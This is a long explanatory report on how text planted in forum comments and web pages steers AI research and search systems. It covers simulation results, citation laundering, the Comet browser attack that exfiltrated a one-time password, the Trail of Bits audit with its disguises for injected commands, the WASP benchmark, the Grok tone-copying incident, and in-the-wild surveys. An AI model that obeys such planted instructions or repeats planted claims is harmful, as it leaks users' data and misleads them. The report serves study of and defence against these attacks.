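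The individual percentages are rough, because each comes from a few dozen questions at most and the systems search differently each time. In the main test, which included the same topic with text of about the same length, the rate was 41.2 percent for Co-STORM, compared with 72.2 percent here. STORM's rate was 43.5 percent there and 66.7 percent here, and OmniThink's was 61.5 percent there and 50 percent here. The test supports the conclusion that one sentence can be enough, but it doesn't establish a precise rate for any given length.

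Some subjects were also easier to attack than others. After retrieving text about an invented roadside assistance company, STORM named the company every time, Co-STORM 66.7 percent of the time and OmniThink 45 percent. The corresponding rates for an invented cryptocurrency were 0 percent for STORM, 30 percent for Co-STORM and 22.2 percent for OmniThink.

Zhang and colleagues guess that an unfamiliar towing company fits naturally into a discussion of local alternatives, while the model treats an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible. The form of the question may matter too. Mention rates were also low for the vacuum cleaner topic (14.3 percent for Co-STORM and 18.2 percent for STORM), where users asked which of two named products was better and so gave the model less reason to bring up a third.

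For the two supplement topics in the main test, hardly any user-written pages recurred, and the systems almost never retrieved an altered page. An attacker can't do much about this by rewording the comment.

### Full threads

Some commercial systems read whole pages instead of snippets, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second test with complete Reddit threads from an archive. They planted about 130 words at the end of up to three threads per topic. The typical thread had about 1,000 words.

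| System | Exposure | Mention rate, exposed runs | Mention rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 35.7% | 52.5% | 18.8% |
| STORM | 75.6% | 40.6% | 30.7% |
| OmniThink | 61.7% | 29.7% | 18.3% |

The planted text made up 0.5 to 3.9 percent of what the systems retrieved but still got into many reports. Zhang and colleagues compare the rates with those for one altered snippet and find them similar for Co-STORM and modestly lower for the other two systems. But the full-thread test altered three pages, so the snippet test that also altered three pages is a fairer comparison. Compared with that test, the mention rate in exposed runs was 9 to 12 percentage points lower in every system, even though the planted text was ten times as long.

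Co-STORM's exposure also fell from 66.1 to 35.7 percent. This may be because the archive covers only Reddit, while some of the altered pages in the snippet test were on other sites.

Adding a comment to a full thread on an established page doesn't completely remove the need for the comment itself to be retrieved. The page's existing content gets it into the results, but the planted passage has to compete again if the system splits the page into chunks and ranks them by similarity. An on-topic recommendation has a fair chance of being selected. A planted instruction unrelated to the question is in much the same position as Chang and colleagues' malicious text, unless it shares a chunk with something relevant or the system passes the whole page to the model. Zhang and colleagues tested only planted claims, so they have no figures for planted instructions.

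### 460 questions about supplements

The supplement questions that Zhang and colleagues collected from Reddit are a harder test because they cover many different compounds. The researchers added it after releasing a draft of their paper, when moderators of supplement forums reported that companies were already trying similar things.

Co-STORM received all 460 questions, most of which concerned peptides and other substances that lack good evidence or regulatory approval. The planted snippet read like a testimonial from someone who had been disappointed by the substance in the question and switched to another, which didn't exist.

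| Stage | Questions | Share of all 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM retrieved the planted text | 99 | 21.5% |
| It cited the text in its notes | 97 | 21.1% |
| The report named the fake compound | 46 | 10.0% |

Co-STORM retrieved the planted text about a third as often as in its main test, probably because the questions had less in common and the same pages came up less often. When it did retrieve the text, it named the fake compound 46.5 percent of the time, close to the 50.6 percent in the main test.

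Ten percent is probably a better estimate than 31 percent for an attacker who can't closely predict what people will ask, but it is still high for advice about a substance that doesn't exist. In one report, the system gave genuine figures from 42 user reviews of a real drug, then added that some users had switched to the fake compound and got better results. The reader would have had no obvious reason to trust the false claim less than the genuine figures.

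### From the simulation to live websites

The snippet tests assume that the search engine displays the planted words, but a real one may well display someone else's. Search engines tend to choose extracts that match the query, so a comment worded like a common question would have a better chance. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how often such a comment would be chosen.

Moderators may also remove the comment first. For a system that reads snippets, the share of reports naming the product is therefore a product of four factors:

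page retrieved × comment still there × words displayed × product named

The simulation measured the first and last factors and set the other two to 1. Suppose that half of such comments survive until the search engine collects the page, and that the snippet shows the planted words a quarter of the time. These two numbers are invented, but with them Co-STORM's rate would fall from 31 percent to about 4 percent:

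0.606 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.506 ≈ 0.038

Moderators may find one-sentence recommendations hard to catch. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that a planted comment is hard to tell from a real user's, since people do recommend restaurants and a forum can't forbid that because a language model might read it. Reddit responded that it has spent 20 years detecting and removing manipulated content. A spokesperson added that such promotion can backfire when users notice it isn't authentic. Neither Zhang nor Reddit gave a removal rate for such comments.

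The test also gave the attacker more information than a real one might have. The researchers chose each target page based on what the same questions had retrieved in clean runs, and they used 80 percent of each topic's questions to prepare the planted text. A real attacker would have to guess typical questions and might choose a less useful page. But a real attacker might also get a better position in a full thread than the very end.

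Nobody has run this test on a commercial product. Zhang and colleagues could not intercept the searches of Gemini or OpenAI Deep Research, and they considered it unethical to post false recommendations on live websites. Gemini repeatedly cites the same user-written pages, which suggests that a planted comment could reach it often. OpenAI Deep Research cites such pages too rarely to tell. Both products use more capable models than GPT-4o-mini, which may or may not be better at spotting an unsupported recommendation.

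## Why does a model repeat or obey what a stranger wrote?

A model can read a planted comment and still not repeat it. In the tests with invented products, the reports often left the product out. The outcome depends on how the model weighs the comment against the other passages it reads, and on whether it treats any of the comment as a command. In at least one well-known case, a chatbot also copied the tone of the posts it was answering.

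### Relevance matters more than references

Researchers call a passage convincing or persuasive if it moves the model's answer towards what the passage claims. Neither word implies that the model holds beliefs.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to find real web pages arguing each side. They gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", told it to use only that text, and recorded which side its answer took. Each paragraph faced at least five opponents, in both orders. Its win rate is:

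win rate(p) = pairings in which the answer agrees with p / all pairings that include p

Paragraphs that closely matched the question in meaning won more often in four of the five models, all but GPT-4. Readability and range of vocabulary made no difference.

The researchers then edited the paragraphs to see what would change the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made a paragraph slightly less convincing, but adding one line that named the question the text was about raised it substantially. A forum thread often has such a line already, because its title is the question someone asked.

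These models date from 2023, and newer ones may weigh evidence differently. The test also left out each page's address and date, so the models often had no way to tell a medical journal from a blog. The results therefore don't show how the models would have responded if clearly told where the text came from.

Relevance can also mislead the parts of a system that choose what the model reads. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, inserted arbitrary sentences into relevant passages and, separately, words from the query into irrelevant ones. Both methods fooled retrievers, rerankers and language models used as relevance judges, and some altered passages received perfect scores. Judges given more careful prompts often missed the insertions too. A sentence planted in a relevant thread can therefore benefit from the thread's relevance both when the system ranks passages and when the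 model weighs them.

### Governments, newspapers and usernames

Models take a statement's source into account when the source is given. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* with questions about invented people, buildings and products, so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. Each question came with two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's date of birth. The researchers credited each table to an invented source: a government agency, a newspaper, a named person or a social media user with a random username.

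They tested 13 open models on 7,440 such conflicts, showing the tables in both orders. For a table A from source x and a table B from source y, they measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of the answer in A:

preference = P(A | A from x, B from y) − P(A | no sources named)

For example, if the probability rises from 50 to 60 percent when a government agency is the source of A and a social media user is the source of B, the preference for the agency is 10 percentage points.

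The models' combined rankings put governments first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. The follower result is the closest evidence so far that a high vote count might make a forum comment more persuasive, although nobody tested votes.

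A named source of any kind also did better than a table marked "No source available". Removing the username from a comment might therefore weaken a planted claim, unless the comment then seems to come from a more credible person nearby, such as the vet in the lawn example. But a missing name may not have the same effect as an explicit label saying there is no source.

#### Saying it twice

Repetition overturned this ranking. Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways:

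| Social media claim | Average change in preference | Side the models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Same table shown twice, from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| One table, credited to two users | 6.2 points | Government |
| Same table shown twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models responded mainly to repetition of the text, and hardly at all to the number of people behind it. One user repeating the table had almost as much effect as two users repeating it, while two users supporting a single copy had little effect. Someone promoting Pellworth Lawn Salt might therefore gain from posting the same comment in several threads, even from one account. A deep-research agent makes many searches, so it has more chances to find several copies.

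Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Retraining one small model and adding a similar instruction worked better, reducing the effect of repetition by up to 79.2 percent.

The models also rarely declined to answer, even though nothing in the tables could settle the disagreement. When the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as a third option and named no sources, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10 percent. Naming the sources made little difference for most models.

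Asking a model which source it considers more credible is an imperfect way to predict these choices. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models' stated preference was for the same source as in their answers, but stronger. In 38, they stated the opposite preference. Similarly, when Wan and colleagues asked models to rate single paragraphs, the ratings had little relation to which paragraphs the models' answers agreed with.

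The experiment used short factual tables and made the models choose an answer without reasoning first, so the exact sizes of these effects may not carry over to a search product. It also tested only direct conflicts between sources, and a planted recommendation often contradicts no other source. No government agency has written about Pellworth Lawn Salt, so a model that prefers government sources has no official page to favour over the comment. The ranking might help with the claim that the product is safe for dogs, but only if the system also retrieved an official page about salt and pets.

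### Often cited, weakly reflected

Commercial search products offer some evidence that models do use user-written pages less. In September 2025, Mochizuki and colleagues collected 4,200 answers about political parties from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models with web search. Low-barrier sources, such as forums and personal sites, made up 30.9 percent of Gemini's citations in the United States and 19.9 percent in Japan.

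The study scored each cited page by its closest sentence match with the answer, and counted a score of at least 0.9 as high, 0.8 to 0.9 as middling and anything lower as weak. Low-barrier pages were more common among the weak matches than among the high ones, where official party sites and other sources that are harder to publish on had a larger share. The pattern was clearest for Gemini, the model that cited low-barrier pages most.

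This looks like the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found, but it could have other explanations. The measure keeps only the best-matching pair of sentences, so a long policy document has more chances to produce a close match than a short post. An answer about a party's position is also likely to resemble the party's own wording. The researchers would have had to show the same text under different publishers' names to separate these effects from the model's treatment of the source. Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that low-barrier pages still influence the answers.

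### When a reputable source gets the credit

A planted claim can also affect an answer that cites a different source. In many systems, the model writes a citation the same way it writes other text, by producing a short label that the software turns into a link. This process does not guarantee that the label refers to the passage that shaped the sentence.

Guo (2026), in *CiteShade*, calls the deliberate use of this weakness "citation laundering". The attacker wants the model to give a false answer and credit it to a trusted source that doesn't support it. In the tests, the model received three sources for each question. Two contained genuine evidence for the correct answer. The third, written by the attacker, stated the false answer as fact and claimed that one of the genuine sources confirmed it, but contained no instructions.

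To find out which source had really shaped an answer, Guo removed the sources one at a time and measured how much the model's probabilities for the answer changed:

influence(i) = KL(p(answer | all sources) ‖ p(answer | all sources except i))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if removing source i changes nothing.

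The results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, on 100 questions were:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| False answer without the attack | 1 |
| False answer with the attack | 68 |
| False answer that also cited the trusted source | 13 |
| Same, with the attacker's text as the strongest influence | 5 |

Getting the model to give the false answer was much easier than controlling which source it cited. In seven of the 13 cases where the model cited the trusted source, that source had the strongest influence on the answer, so Guo counts those citations as honest. This may be because the planted text looked like ordinary reference material and shared much of its vocabulary with the genuine sources. According to the paper's abstract, the attacker's source drove the answer in every case measured, but that result uses a different measure and excludes this version of the attack.

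The other five models varied widely. On the same questions, Qwen3-4B gave the false answer 91 percent of the time and credited the trusted source in 30 percent of all runs. Gemma-4-E4B gave the false answer 85 percent of the time and credited the trusted source in 64 percent of all runs. Qwen2-VL-2B gave the false answer 48 percent of the time but never credited the trusted source, because it rarely wrote citations in the expected form.

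Guo concludes that the models that cite most readily are the most vulnerable. A model that never cites can't credit the wrong source, but the pattern is weak among the models that do cite. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B cited the target source in 60 percent of answers and Gemma in 36 percent, yet the attack led Qwen3-8B to give a false answer and credit the wrong source in only 9 percent of runs.

The set-up also gave the attacker advantages that someone posting on a forum wouldn't have. The planted text used the system's own label for the trusted source, which an outsider normally can't see. The researcher put the trusted source second of three, and the main test model cited the source in that position about four times as often as the first even without an attack.

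A model can also credit the wrong sources when nobody has tried to make it do so. When OmniThink praised the invented restaurant Sol Azteca, for example, it cited the websites of two real competitors.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Most software can keep commands apart from data. If a customer types program code into the name field of a well-built online form, the database stores the code as text and doesn't run it. A language model has no equally firm separation, because the operator's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved pages all reach it as one text. Developers can train the model to give the operator and user more authority than a web page, which makes it less likely to obey a retrieved comment, but no fixed rule in the software prevents it from doing so.

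The wording of a command often doesn't reveal an attack. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives a plausible innocent reason for each of the harmful commands it takes from existing security tests. People sometimes want an assistant to delete one of their Reddit posts, change their email address or send a friend a link to a financial service. These actions are harmful in the tests because a stranger asked for them, so the model has to keep track of who wrote each command.

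#### A Reddit comment and a one-time password

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, showed in August 2025 what can happen when a browser assistant fails to do this. They work for Brave, which makes a web browser, and they tested Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can open pages, click and type on the user's behalf. The demonstration went as follows:

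1. The user opened a Reddit post and clicked a button to summarise the page. One comment contained planted instructions behind a spoiler tag.
2. Comet sent part of the page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request.
3. Following the comment, the assistant opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied their email address.
4. It began a new login with that address, which made Perplexity email the user a one-time password, a short code that proves a person can read the mailbox.
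5. It opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code.
6. It posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker could then use the code to take over the user's Perplexity account. The user had done nothing except ask for a summary.

Web browsers have a rule, called the same-origin policy, that normally prevents one site from reading another's data. For example, a program running on a Reddit page can't read an open Gmail tab. The rule didn't help here because the assistant visited both sites as the user, who is allowed to read their own email. The comment worked with ordinary sentences and didn't need any code.

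Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. On 13 August, Brave's tests suggested that the problem was gone, and Brave published the details a week later. Brave then added a note that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

Brave had a commercial reason to publicise Comet's faults, since it competes with Comet and said in the same post that it was building similar abilities into its own assistant, Leo. But Perplexity acknowledged the problem and tried to fix it, which supports the basic finding. In the post, Brave showed one successful attack and didn't report how often the attack worked.

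#### An audit that Perplexity paid for

Perplexity had already hired the security company Trail of Bits to look for such problems before Comet's launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, published in February 2026, describes the company's tests from April 2025. The testers built several attacks that each sent the user's Gmail messages to a server the testers controlled. As in Brave's demonstration, the user only had to ask for a summary of a page.

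The testers presented the planted text as directions for summarising the page, a security check, a message from the system's operator, or a message from the user. They used these techniques alone or in combination, and each gave the model a reason to treat a stranger's command as legitimate.

One attack worked only because of spelling mistakes the testers made by accident. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant classified the text as fraudulent and ignored it. Trail of Bits called this surprising and didn't explain it. A trivial change might reverse a result, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a system is safe.

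The testers controlled the pages that the assistant read, while Brave's attack used a comment on someone else's site. Some of the testers' attacks also needed a page that redirected the assistant to Gmail. A Reddit user can't make Reddit do that, but they can post a link to a page that does. The four ways of disguising a command need only text, so a commenter could use them as long as the platform didn't remove the post.

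Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, said the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". About three months after the tests, Brave reported an attack that used the same basic weakness, so Perplexity can't have closed every gap. Trail of Bits noted that other agents with access to a user's accounts face attacks similar to those on Comet.

### Attacks begun and attacks completed

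Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built *WASP*, a benchmark that estimates how often such attacks work. It tests agents on versions of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. They argued that earlier tests often gave the attacker too much power, so the attacker in WASP has only the rights of an ordinary user and can't change the website or the agent.

The agent receives a simple task, such as posting a comment on a GitLab issue, and comes across the attacker's text while doing it. On Reddit, the attacker's goals include having the agent change the user's email address, downvote a post or insult another user. On GitLab, they include deleting the user's project.

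These goals take several steps, so an agent can start following the instruction and still fail. *MUZZLE* (2026), a later study of attacks on web agents, counts an end-to-end attack only if the agent both adopts the attacker's goal and completes it. The two rates are related in this way:

P(completed) = P(begun) × P(completed | begun)

In WASP, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 percent of cases, but the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence". *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports WASP's attack success rates as 16 to 86 percent, without specifying whether the agents completed the attacks. The upper figure matches the rate for partial success, so it does not show how many users would have lost their projects or accounts.

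An unfinished attack can still matter if its first step does harm, such as opening a private page and copying its contents. The low completion rate is also fragile protection, because an agent that gets better at long tasks for its user will probably get better at them for an attacker too, unless it also gets better at rejecting planted instructions. Newer models have improved at rejecting them, some more than others.

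WASP may also underestimate what a determined attacker can do. *ceLLMate* (2025), which presents a way to restrict browser agents, points out that the benchmark has only 21 attacker goals, two websites and two user tasks per site. WASP's attacks are fixed texts that don't change when an agent resists them, and few succeed from start to finish. *MUZZLE* instead searches for attacks that work against a particular agent, and its test sites include a classifieds site where users write the listings.

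### Copying the tone of a thread

A model can also pick up a stranger's style without repeating a specific claim or obeying a command. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Adolf Hitler. People on X often tag Grok in a thread to ask for background, and the thread becomes part of what it reads before it replies publicly.

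xAI apologised on 12 July in a post that Observador's *Empresa de Musk pede desculpa por mensagens extremistas do assistente* (2025) reproduces in part. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the explanation at length. According to xAI, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed in use for 16 hours and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones.

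xAI then ran experiments on its instructions to find out which lines were to blame. It identified three. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

xAI said these lines caused Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its usual values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread. Users didn't need to give Grok a command, because xAI had already instructed it to match the language of their posts, and it would have copied polite language in the same way.

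xAI said it had removed the old code and reorganised the system, and that it would publish the new instructions. The explanation fits the way a language model uses its input, but xAI was investigating its own product, and Engadget's account gives no results from the experiments that would let outsiders check it.

The timing also suggests that the old instructions weren't the whole cause. MS NOW's opinion piece *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a reply in which Grok claimed that Jewish executives dominate Hollywood and influence its films with progressive ideas. It dates the conversation to the weekend, apparently before the update on Monday 7 July that xAI blamed. xAI had also changed Grok's public instructions that weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

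On 9 July, Musk gave a somewhat different explanation, saying that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Some people may well have provoked Grok on purpose, but it also produced Nazi references without anyone asking for them. The incident is therefore poor evidence about how easily an attacker could change a model's tone by planting posts, but it does show that an operator's instructions can greatly increase the influence of strangers' posts.

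### When the assistant can use the user's accounts

If a system only writes answers, a person still has to act on a planted claim before most of the harm occurs. Someone who reads that Pellworth Lawn Salt is safe for dogs can check the label, ask a vet or decide not to buy it. An assistant with access to the user's accounts can remove that step. If the user asks it to order the best product for clover, a false recommendation in a comment can lead directly to a purchase, even if the comment contains no command.

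Planted instructions become more dangerous when the assistant can also access private data and send it elsewhere. In the Comet demonstration, the assistant could read a stranger's text, open the user's private email and post on a public website. If it had only been able to read the stranger's text, it could still have written a misleading summary, but it would have had no password to leak and no way to send one.

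An attacker also writes the comment once, while many people may ask their assistants to read the page. Suppose that 10,000 people ask for a summary of the same thread and that the attack works on 2 percent of them. Both numbers are invented, but the attacker would then get into 200 accounts:

10,000 × 0.02 = 200

An attack can therefore be worthwhile even if its success rate looks low in a benchmark. The user may not notice the attack in time to stop it, since an assistant can finish several steps before anyone looks at the screen.

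Some of WASP's attacks try to plant new text through the user's account. One aims to have the agent send another Reddit user a private message promoting a credit score service. A hijacked account has a real posting history, so its comments may get past communities that refuse posts from new accounts. If another person's assistant later reads such a comment, it has little evidence that the account's owner didn't write it.

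## Is this happening outside the laboratory?

People plant text for AI systems on live websites, but researchers and journalists have rarely traced that text to a victim. They have found fake customer-service numbers on web pages and seen commercial AI products repeat them. Reddit moderators describe companies seeding threads to influence AI answers, although the moderators can see only the posts, not the answers. Researchers have also counted thousands of planted instructions but have seldom seen one work on a product that people use. The attack on the Comet browser worked on such a product, but security researchers staged it.

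### Peptides on r/Biohackers

In late May 2026, the moderators of r/Biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new threads about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Members can still discuss both in a single weekly thread. Koebler (2026) reported the change on 3 June in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. The moderators said companies were using the community for answer-engine optimisation (AEO), which means writing or placing web text so that AI systems will retrieve and cite it. Their other reasons were a surge of interest in peptides and members' heavy use of AI.

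404 Media didn't cover Zhang and colleagues' draft paper until 15 June, at least two weeks after the moderators acted. The moderators may have heard about the research earlier, but these dates don't show that either event caused the other.

Jacobs reports in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* that, according to one moderator, companies work out which kinds of question language models favour. An account then posts a vague question that people like to argue about, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. The replies make the thread busy, and some mention the company's brand. Moderators also described "warmed up" accounts, whose posting histories make them look like ordinary members, and said companies pay some real people to take part.

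One of the moderators gave 404 Media an example. Someone asked for advice about high cholesterol and posted screenshots from PepPal, an app for tracking peptide doses. Once the thread had comments, the poster edited the original message to add a link to the app, saying people kept asking for it. The moderator deleted the thread, believing that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments. 404 Media's article doesn't include a response from the makers.

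These accounts depend on the moderators' judgement. The moderator quoted by Jacobs called the work "pattern recognition" and worried about punishing innocent members. An advertisement in the PepPal thread would also have reached thousands of human readers, so the thread alone doesn't show that its author was writing for AI systems.

### A market in Reddit posts

Some companies advertise this service. One, RedRover, offers "an army of agents publishing blog content & reddit posts" and promises to get brands "cited by AI", according to a Search Engine Journal opinion piece that draws on 404 Media's reporting. The advertisement is better evidence of intent than the moderators' suspicions, because the seller says the posts are meant to influence AI answers.

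The piece describes a trade in aged accounts, paid upvotes and ghostwritten threads, which are seller-supplied conversations made to look spontaneous. All three can help a planted comment get around the obstacles that make it less likely to reach a model.

Search Engine Journal says the tactic works today but gives no test results. Its evidence is the advertising, and a company that sells placements has a reason to exaggerate their effect. The simulation with 460 supplement questions makes the claim plausible, since one planted testimonial could put an invented compound into a report. However, the simulation used an open research system and no live posts.

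### Fake phone numbers in AI answers

Fake customer-service numbers provide the best evidence that planted claims reach commercial products, because a company such as an airline can confirm whether a phone number is its own. A claim that one restaurant is better than another can't be checked this way because it is a matter of opinion.

Reports of this fraud go back at least to August 2025, when OECD's *Google AI Overviews Reduce Publisher Traffic and Enable Fraud* (2025) recorded that scammers had used Google's and OpenAI's systems to display fake numbers. According to the entry, users lost money, but its summary is AI-generated, so the entry is weak evidence on its own.

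In December 2025, the security company Aurascape reported that when its researchers asked an AI assistant for the official Emirates reservations number, it gave them a scam call centre's number and described it as official. A question about booking with British Airways produced the same number. Google's AI Overviews also gave several fraudulent numbers for Emirates. Aurascape sells protection against AI risks, so it benefits from publicising them, but the numbers in its examples were wrong.

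The scammers had planted their text in YouTube descriptions, Yelp reviews and WordPress blogs, and on hacked government and university sites. Gizmodo pointed out that the AI systems had retrieved and repeated this text, and that the scammers hadn't corrupted the models themselves. The planted pages copied the wording of likely questions and often used a simple question-and-answer format, as one would expect from the retrieval experiments. Hal Triedman, one of Zhang's co-authors, told 404 Media that a snippet of 11 to 15 words can be especially convincing to a model if it closely resembles the query.

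#### Two victims

DCOD's *Google AI Overviews désormais utilisé pour des arnaques* (2026) describes an American businessman who called a number from an AI Overview to reach the cruise line Royal Caribbean. Someone posing as an employee charged him for a service that is normally free. He later found two suspicious charges on his account, totalling almost $800.

DCOD, a French-language cybersecurity site, says scammers spread such numbers on forums and little-visited review sites. But The Indian Express' *Fake customer care numbers may appear in Google AI Overviews, warns report* summarises a Wired investigation that DCOD also cites, and says it is still unclear how the numbers get into AI Overviews. The businessman's loss is therefore better documented than any forum's role in it.

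In a second case, a traveller tried to change flights with Swiss International Air Lines for a group of six in July 2026. The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reports that she called a number she found through Google and signed a form authorising a card payment. American Express flagged the resulting $4,500 charge as suspicious. She remembered that Google had presented the number as the airline's, but not which page it came from.

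Michelle Couch-Friedman, who investigated the case for The Points Guy, then ran her own searches. Google's AI Mode recommended scam phone numbers for the airline Swiss and cited hacked pages on the websites of the University of California, Merced, and a fertility clinic. It took a fake Royal Caribbean number from a PDF that scammers had put on a US government website. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google's AI Search Results To Target Travelers* reports that an Expedia number came from spam on Google.com.

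Most of the pages Couch-Friedman found were on curated sites that had been hacked, not in user-generated content, so a system that blocked every forum would still have retrieved most of them. She says the scammers prefer university and government sites because Google gives those sites more authority. The authority that search engines give a site sometimes makes hacking it worth the extra effort, at least for scammers who make thousands of dollars per call.

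#### How common are the scams?

Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*, published in September 2026, describes a system that three Israeli researchers built to look for these campaigns. It had detected scammers imitating 374 brands, including airlines, banks and travel sites. That figure doesn't measure how many wrong answers or victims resulted. The researchers also reported thousands of new malicious posts a day on social networks and on government and academic sites, but Globes doesn't say what share were on social networks.

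In a separate test, the security company Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and retail brands. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports that 1.7 percent of the 2,905 answers, or about 49, contained a malicious link. Criminals have a strong reason to target these subjects, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably lower. The test also covered links rather than phone numbers, and it doesn't show who wrote the linked pages.

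### Surveys of planted instructions

Researchers can search for planted instructions more systematically than for planted claims, because many instructions contain recognisable phrases addressed to an AI that a false recommendation lacks. Four surveys from March and April 2026 searched for instructions this way.

The largest study is by Khodayari and colleagues, who confirmed 15,387 instructions and sorted them by purpose. Many had more than one purpose, so the counts below add up to more than the total.

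| Purpose | Typical instruction | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | Produce random numbers or endless text | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting content or personal data | Don't train on this page | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing bots | Include a certain word if you are an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task and do something else | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improving someone's reputation | Write only a positive review | 1,521 | 139 |
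| Stealing data | Reveal the operator's instructions | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption, reputation manipulation and data theft as "offensive". Between 58 and 68 percent of the instructions served at least one of these purposes, depending on how many served more than one. But about 95 percent of the disruptive instructions were just requests for nonsense, mostly aimed at crawlers and scrapers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. The researchers see the main conflict as one between site owners and automated data collection, and a site owner may consider feeding nonsense to a scraper self-defence.

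One website can also distort the totals. Nearly all of the 542 demands to be cited as a source came from a single site, which had put the same text on 540 pages. Counts of websites are therefore a better guide to how many people are doing this.

Google searched several monthly copies of Common Crawl, which Khodayari and colleagues also used, so the two surveys aren't fully independent. Google looked for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, advertising, attempts to keep AI agents away, and requests to add helpful context to summaries. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several websites with commands to delete files on the user's machine.

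Google reported that detections in its malicious category rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no counts, so the rise could have been from 50 to 66 or from 50,000 to 66,000.

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 13 examples from its own monitoring. The most unusual was a page selling "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported attack of its kind on an ad checker, but knows of no confirmed success.

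Unit 42 reports in its text that 9.5 percent of the attempts it detected were meant to bypass content moderation, but its chart shows 5.5 percent. The higher figure is probably correct, because with it the chart's percentages add up to 99.5 instead of 95.5.

The fourth survey, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, describes ten live examples but doesn't estimate how common they are. One example, an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, comes from a website that is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the surveys together would count it twice.

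| Survey | Pages searched | Instructions found | Judged harmful | Comments or site owners' text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion, plus results from two other services | 15,387 | 58–68% "offensive" | Common Crawl only: 1.8% comments and posts, 17.6% hosted listings and similar, 80.6% site operators |
| Google | 2–3 billion in each monthly copy | Not given | Share not given | Not given |
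| Unit 42 | Not given | 13 described | At least 38% rated high or critical | Not given |
| Sewani | Not given | 10 described | All 10 treated as attacks | Not given |

Unit 42's 38 percent is the sum of the chart categories it rates high or critical, using the corrected figure for moderation. The ratings describe what would happen if an instruction worked, not how likely it is to work, so Unit 42 rates a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database as critical even if no assistant would obey it.

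#### How many were in comments?

Only Khodayari and colleagues separated user posts from the rest. They found 220 instructions in comments and other user posts on 127 pages, about one in every 9.4 million pages searched. Some may have been harmless, since forum users sometimes post such instructions to check whether another account is a bot. The published table of purposes doesn't separate comments from site owners' text, so it doesn't show how many of the 220 were attacks.

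Google's scan included forums and blog comments. Like the larger survey, it missed most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawling. Google has left social media for a later study.

Nine of Sewani's ten examples were in hidden page elements, metadata or notes in the page's source code. An ordinary commenter usually can't write in these places, so the site's operator or an intruder probably put the text there. The tenth was in a visible box on the page, and Sewani doesn't establish who wrote it.

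Attackers also build their own pages for this purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, attackers disguised a page as documentation for a piece of Python software. They used it to instruct AI coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, paid for through the attackers' cryptocurrency wallet. They also manipulated search rankings so that agents would find the page, a step that attackers can skip if they post a comment on an established forum.

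#### Organised attacks or copied jokes?

Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani nevertheless thinks that similar wording on several sites suggests organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues also found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of all instructions. But people copy jokes and anti-scraping tips from one another, so repeated wording doesn't necessarily mean that one group is responsible.

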